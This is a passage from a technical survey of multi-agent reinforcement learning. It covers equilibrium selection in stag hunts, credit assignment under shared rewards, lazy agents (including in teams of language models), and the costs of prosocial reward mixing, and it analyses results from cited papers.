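In a stag hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a hunter, and the poor equilibrium can remain an equilibrium under a team reward, as joint foraging does in the running example.

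Claus and Boutilier (1998) isolated this problem in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* by studying games in which both agents always receive the same reward. Their penalty game has three actions, labelled A, B and C below. Each cell shows the reward each agent gets.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | 0 | k |
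| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | k | 0 | 10 |

Matching on A and matching on C are equally good equilibria, each worth 10. Matching on B is a third equilibrium, worth only 2. If one agent chooses A and the other chooses C, they receive a penalty k, which is zero or negative. Prosocial mixing has no effect here at any weight, because each agent's own reward already equals the average.

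While the partner is still choosing at random, actions A and C each bring (10 + k)/3 on average and B brings 2/3, so B looks better whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30. Both agents therefore play B more often, which makes B a better choice for each. Claus and Boutilier trained pairs of Q-learners whose exploration faded over time, running 100 trials for each setting. Pairs reached either of the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew, and at −100 they were virtually certain to end up at B.

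The best action can look bad even when the partner has already found it, because the agent's average reward includes the effects of exploratory mistakes that the partner will eventually stop making. If the partner plays A except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it tries B and C equally often, then at k = −100 action A earns 10 − 60ε on average and B earns ε. B therefore looks better than A once the partner explores more than about 16% of the time.

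Seeing the partner's actions doesn't solve this problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned a separate value for each pair of actions, so they could learn that A with A gives a reward of 10. These agents still weighted each value by how often the partner had played its action in that pair, and the penalty led them to choose B too. Claus and Boutilier show that both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium if exploration decreases suitably, but not necessarily to a good one.

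Agents that were optimistic about their partners did better. One rule rated each action by the best reward it could bring, weighted by the chance that the partner would make the matching choice. At k = −10, pairs using this rule always reached an outcome with a reward of 10. Agents that assumed a perfect match for every action did badly because they could not settle on A or C. Lenient learners apply a related idea by ignoring some of the low rewards they receive early on.

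### What a shared reward costs in information

Even when a game has only one good equilibrium, an agent under a team reward has to work out whether its own action or another agent's caused a change in reward. This is the credit assignment problem, and it grows as agents share more of their rewards.

Suppose that switching from one action to another changes the agent's own reward by d on average and leaves everyone else's alone. Suppose too that all N rewards vary at random, independently and with the same variance σ². The agent's objective gives its own reward the weight a = 1 − w + w/N and each other reward the weight b = w/N. The switch therefore changes the objective by ad, while the variance of the objective is σ²[a² + (N − 1)b²]. The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the variance and shrinks with the square of the difference. Compared with a selfish learner,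 each sample therefore holds this fraction of usable information:

a² / [a² + (N − 1)b²].

The table gives the result for five agents. Its last two columns repeat the thresholds from the running example's five-agent hunt, where an agent should join if the chance that all four others hunt is at least q*.

| Group weight w | Usable information per sample | Samples needed, relative to a selfish agent | q* | How often each other agent must hunt |
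|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.83 | 95.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 1.02 | 0.67 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 0.75 | 64% | 1.6 | 0.33 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 2.7 | 0.23 | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 0.17 | 64% |

The threshold falls steadily with w, but most of the information is lost as w approaches 1. Raising w from 0 to 0.5 lowers q* by a third of a point and loses 10% of the information, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers q* by the same amount but loses another 70 percentage points. The contrast is sharper in larger groups, because the usable information at w = 0.5 stays above 88% whatever the group size, but under a team reward it is 1/N, or 1% for a hundred agents.

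These figures depend on the assumptions about noise. If all the rewards rose and fell together, say because some episodes were easier than others, the fraction would be a². For five agents, that is 36% at w = 0.5 and 4% at w = 1.

The calculation also leaves out an action's effect on others, which is easier to detect with a team reward. When the last of five agents joins the hunt, each of the other four gains 6, but a selfish agent learns only from its own gain of 1. The team average rises by 5, and averaging five independent rewards cuts the variance to a fifth, so each sample of the team reward holds 125 times as much information about whether to join as a sample of the agent's own reward. A team reward therefore helps agents learn choices that matter mainly to teammates, though it works poorly for learning private skills, such as finding a route to the stag.

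### How one agent's success can make another lazy

Besides noise, team rewards can create a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and the other learns to do almost nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens. While the second agent is still unskilled, its attempts get in the first agent's way and lower the team reward, so the second agent stops trying.

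They illustrate this with a two-player football team that receives a reward for each goal. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. Suppose the stronger player scores from 30% of chances and the weaker from 5%. If only its own goals counted, the weaker player would gain 0.05 expected goals by shooting. Under a team reward, its shot replaces one by the stronger player and lowers the team's expected goals by 0.25, so it stops shooting and never discovers whether practice would have made it the better striker.

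No amount of extra data would correct this, because the team reward is right that the weaker player should not shoot today. Partial sharing helps only if the shared part is small. With group weight w, the weaker player shoots if

(1 − w/2) × 0.05 > (w/2) × 0.30,

which requires w to be below 2/7, or about 0.29. Agents whose attempts don't displace each other could share much more without this effect.

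Sunehag and colleagues observed laziness when a single network controlled both agents. Training the agents separately on the team reward caused a different problem, because each agent saw only a small area around itself. When a teammate scored out of sight, the agent received a reward for whatever it was doing at the time.

### Dividing the team's value among its members

Their remedy, value decomposition, keeps the team reward but changes how the agents learn from it. Each agent has its own network, which assigns a value to each action from what that agent has seen. The sum of these individual values serves as the prediction of the team's future reward:

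Q(all observations, all actions) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N.

Training compares this sum with the rewards the team actually gets and passes the error back through the addition to every network. No agent receives an individual reward. A network can't predict a reward that depends on events its agent never saw, so the network of the agent that did see them tends to learn to predict that reward. After training, the agents can act separately because the sum is highest when each picks its own highest-valued action.

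Sunehag and colleagues compared several designs on seven two-player grid tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes for each. Designs with value decomposition clearly outperformed both separate learners and a central controller without it. In one task, Fetch, the team gets 3 points when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it brings the item back. The two agents' learned values rose separately in this task, each just before its own agent earned points for the team.

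Decomposition did not always prevent laziness. In a version of Fetch where the agents had to share one narrow corridor, a design with separate networks produced a lazy agent. The agents solved the task when they shared network weights and each was told its role. With shared weights, one agent's progress also improves the other, so neither falls behind permanently. But sharing weights caused problems in a task where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's.

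Splitting the value does not solve the penalty game either. If the agents have tried all nine combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum ranks each action by its average payoff across the partner's actions. At k = −100, B therefore ranks far above the other two actions, as it did for the original Q-learners. The method improves credit assignment, but an agent can still blame a good action for losses that its partner's exploration caused.

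In an older approach, Tumer and Wolpert (2004) give each agent a difference reward, which is the team's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had taken a default action. The subtraction removes every reward the agent could not have affected, along with the noise those rewards add. It doesn't change which action is best, because the subtracted amount is the same whatever the agent does. In the five-agent hunt, q* therefore stays at 1/6 and joint foraging remains an equilibrium. Sunehag and colleagues note that difference rewards can be impractical, because the designer has to know enough about the whole system's state to calculate what would have happened.

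More recent methods try to estimate this individual contribution. *COSAC* (2026) considers agents that act in turn and share one reward. It includes a small test game with known rewards, where the true credit for each action can be calculated exactly. In that game, COSAC's estimates had the lowest error of the methods compared, even when the value of one agent's action depended heavily on what the others did, while a rival method did worse as the team grew.

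In *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) present a method for training teams that get feedback only at the end of an episode. It compares finished episodes by outcome, learns a reward model from the comparisons, and derives a separate reward for each agent. It had the highest average score on 15 of 16 benchmark scenarios, mostly simulated battles and robot control. They caution that their theoretical guarantee applies to the learned reward rather than the real one, so an agent could still learn to score well under a faulty reward model.

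A designer can also ask a language model to judge who contributed. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), a language model ranks situations from each agent's point of view, and the rankings become individual rewards. In an example episode of a rescue game, an agent loses reward when it does nothing useful while its teammate makes major progress. The paper infers that the method avoids lazy agents, but one episode is weak evidence. An agent that is rightly waiting for its teammate would also lose reward.

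### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Lazy agents have also appeared in teams of language models that solve problems together. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined ReMA, an earlier training method in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. The two take turns, and both receive the same reward for a correct final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or only summarised what the planner had written.

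To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to one step of the dialogue and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents influenced the next step before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell toward zero as training went on. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the trained pair scored 74.4%, slightly below the untrained pair's 75.0%. Instructions against trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6%.

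Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula rather than to the shared reward itself. The formula divides each dialogue's effect by its number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a four-turn dialogue both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice as much reinforcement. Dialogues with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training reinforces them more. Zhang and colleagues add that the formula also penalises a short failure less than a long one, but their theorem implies the reverse, because dividing by fewer turns makes each turn count for more. The bias toward laziness should therefore be strongest on problems that the pair usually solves.

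The corrected method drops the division, rewards steps that influence what follows, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks for two models of different sizes from the same family.

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
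| Two agents, corrected method | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on all four benchmarks they checked when they either restored the division or removed the reward for influence. Some of these differences come from very few problems. On one 30-problem test, the full method solved 6 and the two altered versions solved 4 each.

Sometimes the reward favors leaving an agent idle. *s³* (2026) trains teams of language models with a reward that depends on whether at least one agent finds the right answer, minus a penalty of up to 25% for the text the team generates. The paper rejects a sum over agents because it would increase the reward with team size alone, and an average because it would encourage agents to work separately and then argue until they reach a consensus.

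Under such a reward, an agent's effort matters only if everyone else fails. Suppose five agents each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem if they use their full allowance of text. If all five work, the team's average reward is 0.727. If one stays silent, the team fails slightly more often but uses less text, and the average rises to 0.75. Better credit assignment would only teach the fifth agent to be idle sooner, so a designer who wants all five to work on such problems has to change the reward.

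The largest recent test of a plain shared reward found that it can work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to run whole organisations, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. Every agent in an organisation received the same credit for the outcome, with no estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Most of that gain came from extra computation, because a single agent that could generate the same amount of text recovered about four fifths of it. The single agent took about three times as long.

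Several features of this training discourage laziness. All the agents use the same network weights, as in the design that solved the one-corridor version of Fetch. The organisation loses reward if it hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, and in several environments the training ignores runs that earn nothing, so that agents don't learn to avoid losses by doing nothing. The success of *Avalon-M1* therefore doesn't establish that a shared reward alone would prevent laziness among nine agents.

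It does suggest that enough data can make up for noise from teammates. Zarov and colleagues also point to work from 2020 and 2022 in which agents trained with PPO on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment. The developers of Kimi K2.5 were more cautious. According to Zarov and colleagues, they trained only the agent that coordinates the others and kept the rest fixed, citing unclear credit and unstable training.

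### Sharing only part of the reward

A designer can also reduce the credit problem by letting agents keep some of their own reward, at least for a while. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that plays the video game Dota 2. Each agent's reward was a mix of its own and the team average. The weight on the team average, called "team spirit", is the same as w. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI ultimately wanted a weight of 1 because only the team's success mattered, but it started with a lower weight to reduce gradient variance early in training and gradually raised it.

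This agrees with the noise calculation if variability is measured relative to the signal. The average of five independent rewards varies less than a single reward, but an agent's own contribution to it shrinks even more. Early in training, agents mostly need to learn individual skills, such as moving and fighting, which are the hardest to learn from a team reward.

Starting with a low weight would be risky in a stag hunt. In the two-agent running example, with exact gradients, a step size of 0.01 and both agents initially hunting half the time, selfish agents each hunt less than 5/12 of the time after four updates. Because 5/12 is the belief threshold under a team reward, raising the weight to w = 1 at that point no longer helps, and both agents learn to forage. If they had shared all rewards from the start, they would have learned to hunt. A gradual schedule works only if the agents cannot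 settle on the safe outcome before the weight is high enough.

Other researchers have kept a partly selfish objective throughout. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) studied agents that share a task but have individual preferences about how to do it. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, cite earlier work in which agents working on a single group's task did best when they also considered their own preferences, and extend the idea to populations of several teams.

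An agent's "credo" is three weights, adding up to 1, on its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. When the team weight is zero, the population weight is the group weight w. Radke and colleagues trained such agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and on Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. They found two settings without full common interest in which the population earned far more than when every agent cared only about the population average. The best gain was over 30%, and rewards were spread fairly evenly.

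Changed incentives do not fully explain this. Radke and colleagues calculated when a single round of the prisoner's dilemma rewards cooperation, and found that agents also learned to cooperate in several settings where it does not. In these games, full common interest gives an agent at least as strong a reason to cooperate as mixed objectives do, so mixed objectives must have some advantage in learning. Credit assignment is a plausible explanation, though smaller teams could also help by making it easier for agents to divide up the work.

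### Self-interest levels measured in trained agents

Willis and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how much sharing trained agents need. In their 2025 experiments, they estimated the self-interest level s*, the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain and not at all once a patch is picked bare. Clean Up is a seven-agent version of the river game. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of several colours, some of which mainly benefit the other agents.

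Willis and colleagues estimated s* by training agents, because it can't be calculated directly in games this complex. They first trained agents on their own rewards, adding them one at a time. In Commons Harvest this worked well with up to four agents, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. Starting from these selfish agents, the researchers then lowered s in steps, training for another 9,000 episodes at each step, in five independent runs. They took s* to be the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any s.

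The table gives the average totals around the critical values. The second column shows the group weight w that corresponds to s, and the third shows the noise calculation for seven agents. With a full team reward, s is 1/7 and the usable information is 14%.

| s | w | Usable information | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.64 | 81% | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.78 | 60% | 295 | 3,646 |
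| 0.29 | 0.82 | 51% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 40% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.91 | 32% | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.95 | 23% | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues conclude that s* lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At these levels an agent values its own reward two to three times as much as any one other agent's. In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and earned only its share of the reward from apples the others picked.

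In both games the highest average came at the estimated self-interest level, s*. New agents that had previously only played alone, trained without lowering s in steps, learned to cooperate both at s* and under a full team reward, but again did best at s*. The advantage over sharing more is uncertain, however. In the first set of runs, the differences between s* and the next two lower values, at which agents share more, were well within what chance could produce with five runs (p-values of 0.17 to 0.27).

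Willis and colleagues suggest that agents that keep more of their own reward may avoid credit assignment problems and laziness, but they did not test this. The noise calculation makes their suggestion plausible, since an agent at s* gets roughly three times as much usable information per sample as one with a team reward. Repeating the comparison with difference rewards would test it. If agents with a team reward do worse because of poor credit assignment, removing the noise should close the gap between them and agents at s*.

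In Commons Harvest, the agents did poorly partly because they were too active rather than too lazy. Even under a team reward, seven agents together collected less than one agent playing alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in an empty corner while the seventh picked apples as it had learned to do alone.

These thresholds for social dilemmas do not carry over to stag hunts. In Commons Harvest, an agent always earns more by overharvesting, so sharing has to change its best choice. Once it does, even a selfish group can learn to stop overharvesting. In the running example, a group that is foraging cannot learn to hunt stag in the same way at any level of sharing up to a team reward.

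Externality Mushrooms was not a social dilemma, and sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among everyone. Eating either makes more of the same colour grow. With five agents, eating a green mushroom gives an agent only 0.4 points immediately, but it leads the others to eat more green ones later, so even a selfish agent does better with green in the long run. Agents trained as a full group from the start ate almost only red. Those trained alone at first, when a green mushroom gave them the full 2 points, learned to eat green ones and kept doing so as others joined.

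## When prosocial mixing costs more than it gains

Noisy rewards and lazy agents arise mainly when agents share too much of their reward or share it among too many others. But prosocial mixing can also backfire when only one agent is prosocial, its prosocial weight is moderate, and it has a single partner. The case for making that agent prosocial assumes that its partner learns, that both players prefer the same equilibrium, that their rewards are comparable, and that the agent can observe its partner's reward.

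### Partners that do not adapt

Suppose the agent in the running example has α = 0.5 and believes that its partner will hunt with probability 0.45. Its threshold is 5/12, or about 0.42, so it hunts. Its own expected reward is 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 4 = −1.3, whereas foraging would give it 1. Hunting instead of foraging raises its partner's expected reward from −1.25 to 1.45 and the total by 0.4, but lowers the agent's own by 2.3 in every round.

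A designer who cares only about the agent's own reward can still accept the loss of 2.3 per round, because the agent gets 2 per round instead of 1 once the partner has learned to hunt. If the partner hunts 45% of the time for 20 rounds and always hunts after that, the agent loses 46 and needs 46 rounds of joint hunting to recover it. If the partner has only a one in four chance of ever learning, and the agent gives up after 20 rounds if it hasn't, at least 184 rounds must remain after those 20 for the attempt to break even on average.

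A prosocial agent hunts stag because its partner's reward is part of its objective. The learning algorithm doesn't calculate whether hunting will influence the partner, so the agent keeps hunting even with a partner that never adapts. Peysakhovich and Lerer concede that an agent does better to play selfishly if its partner isn't adaptive enough.

This loss occurs only when a fixed partner hunts between 5/12 and 5/6 of the time. Below that range, both prosocial and selfish agents learn to forage, and above it, both learn to hunt. Within the range, the prosocial agent earns 5 − 6y less per round than a selfish one, where y is the partner's probability of hunting. If y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.52 per round. With partners that learn by exact gradients, the same weight, α = 0.5, gains the agent about 0.23 per round after convergence. In a mixed population,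 about 70% of partners would have to be learners for α = 0.5 to increase the agent's average payoff.

### Games that are partly prisoner's dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner does best by defecting against a prosocial agent. In Babes and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so an agent with α above 1/4 cooperates whatever its partner does. At α = 0.5, the agent gets 0 per round and its selfish partner gets 4. An adaptive partner makes the outcome worse for the agent in this game because it learns to exploit the agent's cooperation.

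Many environments contain both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, and designers usually set one weight for both. Suppose some rounds are this prisoner's dilemma, the rest are the running example, and the agent learns each game separately. With α = 0.5 and a selfish partner that follows exact gradients, the agent gains about 0.23 on average in each stag hunt round and loses 1 in each prisoner's dilemma round. It has a net loss once prisoner's dilemmas make up more than about 18% of rounds. A weight of 0.2 would avoid exploitation in this dilemma, but it would raise the share of starting points that lead to joint hunting only from 5.6% to 12.5%, compared with 28% at α = 0.5.

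In *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tested both games by pairing an agent trained to value its partner's estimated return with an ordinary PPO learner. Their prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs above. Their stag hunt pays 4 for joint hunting, 3 for foraging beside a hunter and −1 for hunting alone. Pairs of PPO learners ended with a combined payoff of 4 in the stag hunt, which suggests joint foraging pays 2 each.

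| Average reward at the end of training | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always cooperates, with a PPO partner | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Its PPO partner | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Each agent in a pair of PPO learners | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Each agent when one switches between cooperating and punishing | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The cooperative agent earned less than a member of a PPO pair in the prisoner's dilemma but more in the stag hunt, although its stag hunt rewards varied widely between runs. Morri and colleagues call it easily exploited in both games, which is misleading for the stag hunt, because a PPO learner that forages while its partner hunts gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by hunting too. If the cooperative agent always hunted, the two agents' average rewards imply that its partner joined it in nearly 80% of rounds. The cooperative agent fell short of the full reward because the two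 didn't always coordinate, which also reduced its partner's reward.

### Conditional cooperation and its limits

The usual remedy for exploitation, shown in the last row of the table, is to cooperate only as long as the partner does. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) build agents that start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation, and later try to return to mutual cooperation. These agents still learn their cooperative policy from shared rewards, by maximizing the sum of all agents' rewards.

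Morri and colleagues use a similar rule. Their agent adds up how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the sum passes a threshold, the agent switches for a fixed number of rounds to a policy trained to lower the partner's return, then cooperates again. The agent came close to the maximum total in both games, even when it learned its two policies while playing against the PPO learner.

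Such a rule can change a partner's behaviour only if withdrawing cooperation lowers the partner's payoff. Withdrawal reduces a defector's payoff from 4 to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and a forager's from 3 to 2 in Morri and colleagues' stag hunt. But in the running example c = m, so a forager gets 1 whether or not the agent hunts. Withdrawing protects the agent from further injury but gives a foraging partner no new reason to hunt.

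The agent also has to detect whether its partner is cooperating. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) addresses games in which a partner's actions are partly hidden. Its agents decide whether to cooperate solely from their own past rewards, which is enough for good strategies in a large class of games. But in the running example, an agent that has gone back to foraging gets 1 every round whatever its partner does. It can't tell from its rewards that the partner has started to hunt, so it would have to risk another −4 to find out.

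An agent that judges its partner only by its own rewards can also mistake bad luck for defection. If the stag sometimes gored two hunters who had both turned up, the agent would punish a loyal partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that agents sometimes need to understand the intentions behind an action as well as its consequences.

Punishment may add little when the main difficulty is coordination. Morri and colleagues also tested agents in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game. When paired with a PPO learner, the agent that always cooperated reached a total of 18 and the switching agent reached 16, compared with 14 for two PPO learners. The results varied too much between runs to establish this order, but there is no sign in them that switching helped more than always cooperating.

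### Players who prefer different equilibria

A single prosocial agent can lead its partner to joint hunting because both prefer that outcome. This argument doesn't hold if they disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the game below, each cell lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

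The agent prefers to match on A, while its partner prefers to match on B. A selfish agent plays A if it thinks its partner will play A with probability above 0.4. At α = 0.5, matching on A is worth 2 to the agent and matching on B is worth 3, so its threshold for playing A rises to 0.6.

If the partner is selfish and both follow exact gradients in small, equal steps, this change cuts the share of starting points that lead to A from 32% to 18%. The prosocial agent's average reward after convergence falls from 2.32 to 2.18, while its partner's rises from 3.04 to 3.46. The total increases, which might satisfy a designer who controls both agents, but one who cares only about the prosocial agent's own reward would do better to leave it selfish.

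Mixing may also fail to settle the conflict when both agents are prosocial. In a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, each player gets 2 for matching on its own favourite and 1 for matching on the other's. At α = 0.5, both equilibria are worth 1.5 to each player, so neither player prefers one over the other. Above 0.5, each player prefers the other's favourite, so they disagree again.

### Rewards on different scales

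Even when both players prefer the same equilibrium, the effect of α depends on the units of their rewards. Suppose a designer divides all the partner's rewards in the running example by 10. A selfish partner would make the same choices as before. But an agent with α = 0.5 now counts the partner's injury a tenth as much, and its belief threshold rises from 0.42 to 0.76. If the designer instead multiplies the partner's rewards by 10, the threshold falls to 0.08.

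If both agents have α = 0.5 and one has rewards ten times the other's, the agent with the smaller rewards behaves as if its α were 0.91, and its partner as if its α were 0.09. These effective weights still add up to 1, so joint hunting remains risk-dominant by the sum rule. However, the agent with the smaller rewards is willing to hunt with very unreliable partners and bears most of the risk of hunting alone.

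*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with unequal rewards or abilities. In one of its games, Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, one colour for each agent. An agent normally gets 1 for any coin, and taking a coin of its partner's colour reduces the partner's reward by 2. In the unequal version, one agent gets 0.5 per coin and reduces its partner's reward by 3 when it takes a coin of the partner's colour. The other agent gets 1.5 per coin and reduces its partner's reward by 1.

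If we count only these immediate rewards, the low-reward agent stops taking its partner's coins once α exceeds 0.14, but the high-reward agent stops only once α exceeds 0.6. With α = 0.5 for both, the low-reward agent would leave its partner's coins alone while the high-reward agent would keep taking them.

Demir and colleagues trained agents with two preferences that compare rewards between agents, not with prosocial mixing. Inequity aversion penalizes an agent for earning less or more than others. Their form of social value orientation penalizes departures from a target ratio between an agent's own reward and the others' average. The agents played Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Half received a reward of 0.5 per apple and half received 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were so far behind that they stopped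 moving. Under social value orientation, they used the beam on high-reward agents, which narrowed the gap in rewards.

A prisoner's dilemma from the same paper shows how such comparisons go wrong. One of two prisoners has a previous conviction, which adds five years to that prisoner's sentence in every outcome. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three, so the betrayer appears to deserve help. Prosocial mixing avoids this error because a fixed addition to the partner's reward doesn't change which action is best, but it is still sensitive to differences in scale.

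To fix this, Demir and colleagues measure each agent's recent reward relative to its lowest and highest values so far. They also give agents with more influence over others a larger social weight, which the designer has to set. In the unequal version of Coins, agents with these changes learned faster to collect only their own coins.

In a stag hunt, this rescaling could hide the better equilibrium. An agent in the running example that has foraged and hunted alone, but never hunted with its partner, has had rewards from −4 to 1, so foraging already gets the top score of 1 on the agent's scale. That score falls to 0.83 only after the first joint hunt, which gives a reward of 2. Rescaling also treats a trivial loss for one agent and a ruinous loss for another as equal if each is the worst that agent has had.

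### Estimating rewards that the agent cannot see

In simulations, a designer can pass each agent its partner's reward. In other settings, an agent may see what its partner does without learning how the partner values the result. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent estimates the other agents' rewards from its own experience. During training, an agent sees the others' observations and actions but only its own reward. It learns to predict that reward from what happens to it, then applies the same model to what happens to the others. For example, an agent that has earned 10 by leaving through an open door will estimate a reward of 10 for another agent at the door.

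The experiments tested this in three games. In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 reward each, before the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. The other two games are versions of Clean Up with five agents and Commons Harvest with seven. In Commons Harvest, agents can also fire a beam that reduces its target's reward by 50.

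The preference closest to prosocial mixing adds a multiple of the other agents' average outcome to the agent's own. The table compares the results of three kinds of PPO learner, averaged over eight runs. The learners in the last column use their estimates to weight policy updates rather than adding them to the reward.

| Result | Own reward only | Others' true rewards | Estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
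| Escape Room, total | −0.3 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Clean Up, total | 248 | 1,530 | 1,286 |
| Clean Up, poorest agent | 5 | 0 | 83 |
| Commons Harvest, total | 211 | 657 | 416 |
| Commons Harvest, poorest agent | 28 | 0.6 | 8.5 |

Estimates produced about nine tenths of the improvement that true rewards did in Escape Room, four fifths in Clean Up and less than half in Commons Harvest. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the poorest agent was better off with estimates than with true rewards. But the last two columns differ both in where the agents' information comes from and in how they use it. When Mohamed and colleagues added the estimates to the reward, as they did with the true rewards, the total in Clean Up was almost the same, at 1,512. In Escape Room, however, these agents never got out, because they had never reached an open door and so had no reward from which to learn that it was valuable.

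The same difficulty would arise in a stag hunt on a grid, which Mohamed and colleagues did not test. An agent that has never caught a stag with its partner cannot predict what the partner would gain from one.

An agent that estimates its partner's reward from its own also puts both rewards on the same scale. If the partner's rewards in the running example were ten times larger, the agent would still count a goring as −4 and its threshold would stay at 0.42. This helps if only the units differ, but it is a mistake if the partner really suffers more. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by making apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Agents with estimated rewards still cooperated, but even agents with true rewards did not favour those that valued apples more. The test therefore does not show whether estimated rewards would mislead an agent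 that would otherwise respond to the difference.

The method worked less well in larger groups. In Escape Room, the version in the table reached 93% of the best total with five agents and 69% with ten, but with twelve it earned nothing. Its updates depend on the average of the other agents' outcomes, so each agent's outcome counts for less as the group grows.

### Stag hunt results without shared rewards

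Morri and colleagues' method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, also avoids using the partner's reward. Their agent learns a value for each combination of its own action and its partner's, and a separate model predicts the partner's action. The agent estimates the partner's value as what it would expect to earn if it played the partner's predicted action and the partner played its own. It then adds a multiple of this estimate to its own value.

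In a symmetric one-round game, this closely resembles the objective Rᵢ + βRⱼ, except that the predicted action can depend on the agent's own choice. If the model predicts that the partner will match that choice, the added term compares joint hunting with joint foraging. In the running example, it then favours hunting by 1, whatever the partner actually does. The partner's true reward favours hunting by 6y, where y is the partner's probability of hunting, so at the same β reward mixing gives a stronger incentive to hunt whenever y is above 1/6. The method requires both players to have the same actions and to rank the outcomes in the same order. It is also unclear how much information about the partner it requires. Morri and colleagues state that it works without access to other agents' policies, but their formula for the policy update averages over the partner's actual action probabilities.

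They added the new term to MASAC, a multi-agent algorithm that learns both values and a policy, and trained pairs of identical agents with five random seeds. In the stag hunt, the pairs quickly reached the maximum total payoff of 8 and stayed there, including when one player had somewhat different payoffs. The six other algorithms all did worse, including MASAC without the new term and QMIX, which trains agents on their combined reward.

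Morri and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms fully cooperative methods with shared rewards. The stag hunt results support a narrower claim, because QMIX was the only method they used to represent reward sharing. If the payoff for joint foraging is 2, selfish agents in their game should hunt when they believe the chance that their partner will hunt is above 3/4. For agents that weight both rewards equally, this threshold falls to 1/4. Two untrained agents that shared rewards equally, and were each equally likely to hunt or forage at first, should therefore learn to hunt. Joint hunting would be risk-dominant if each agent put any weight above 0.25 on the other's reward. Since equal sharing favours hunting in this game, QMIX's failure probably has more to do with how it learns than with sharing rewards.

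The comparison with ordinary MASAC is more informative, indicating that the added term helps MASAC find the better equilibrium in a two-player game. To show an advantage over prosocial mixing, Morri and colleagues would have to train MASAC agents on mixed rewards at several values of α.

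## Other ways to reach the better equilibrium

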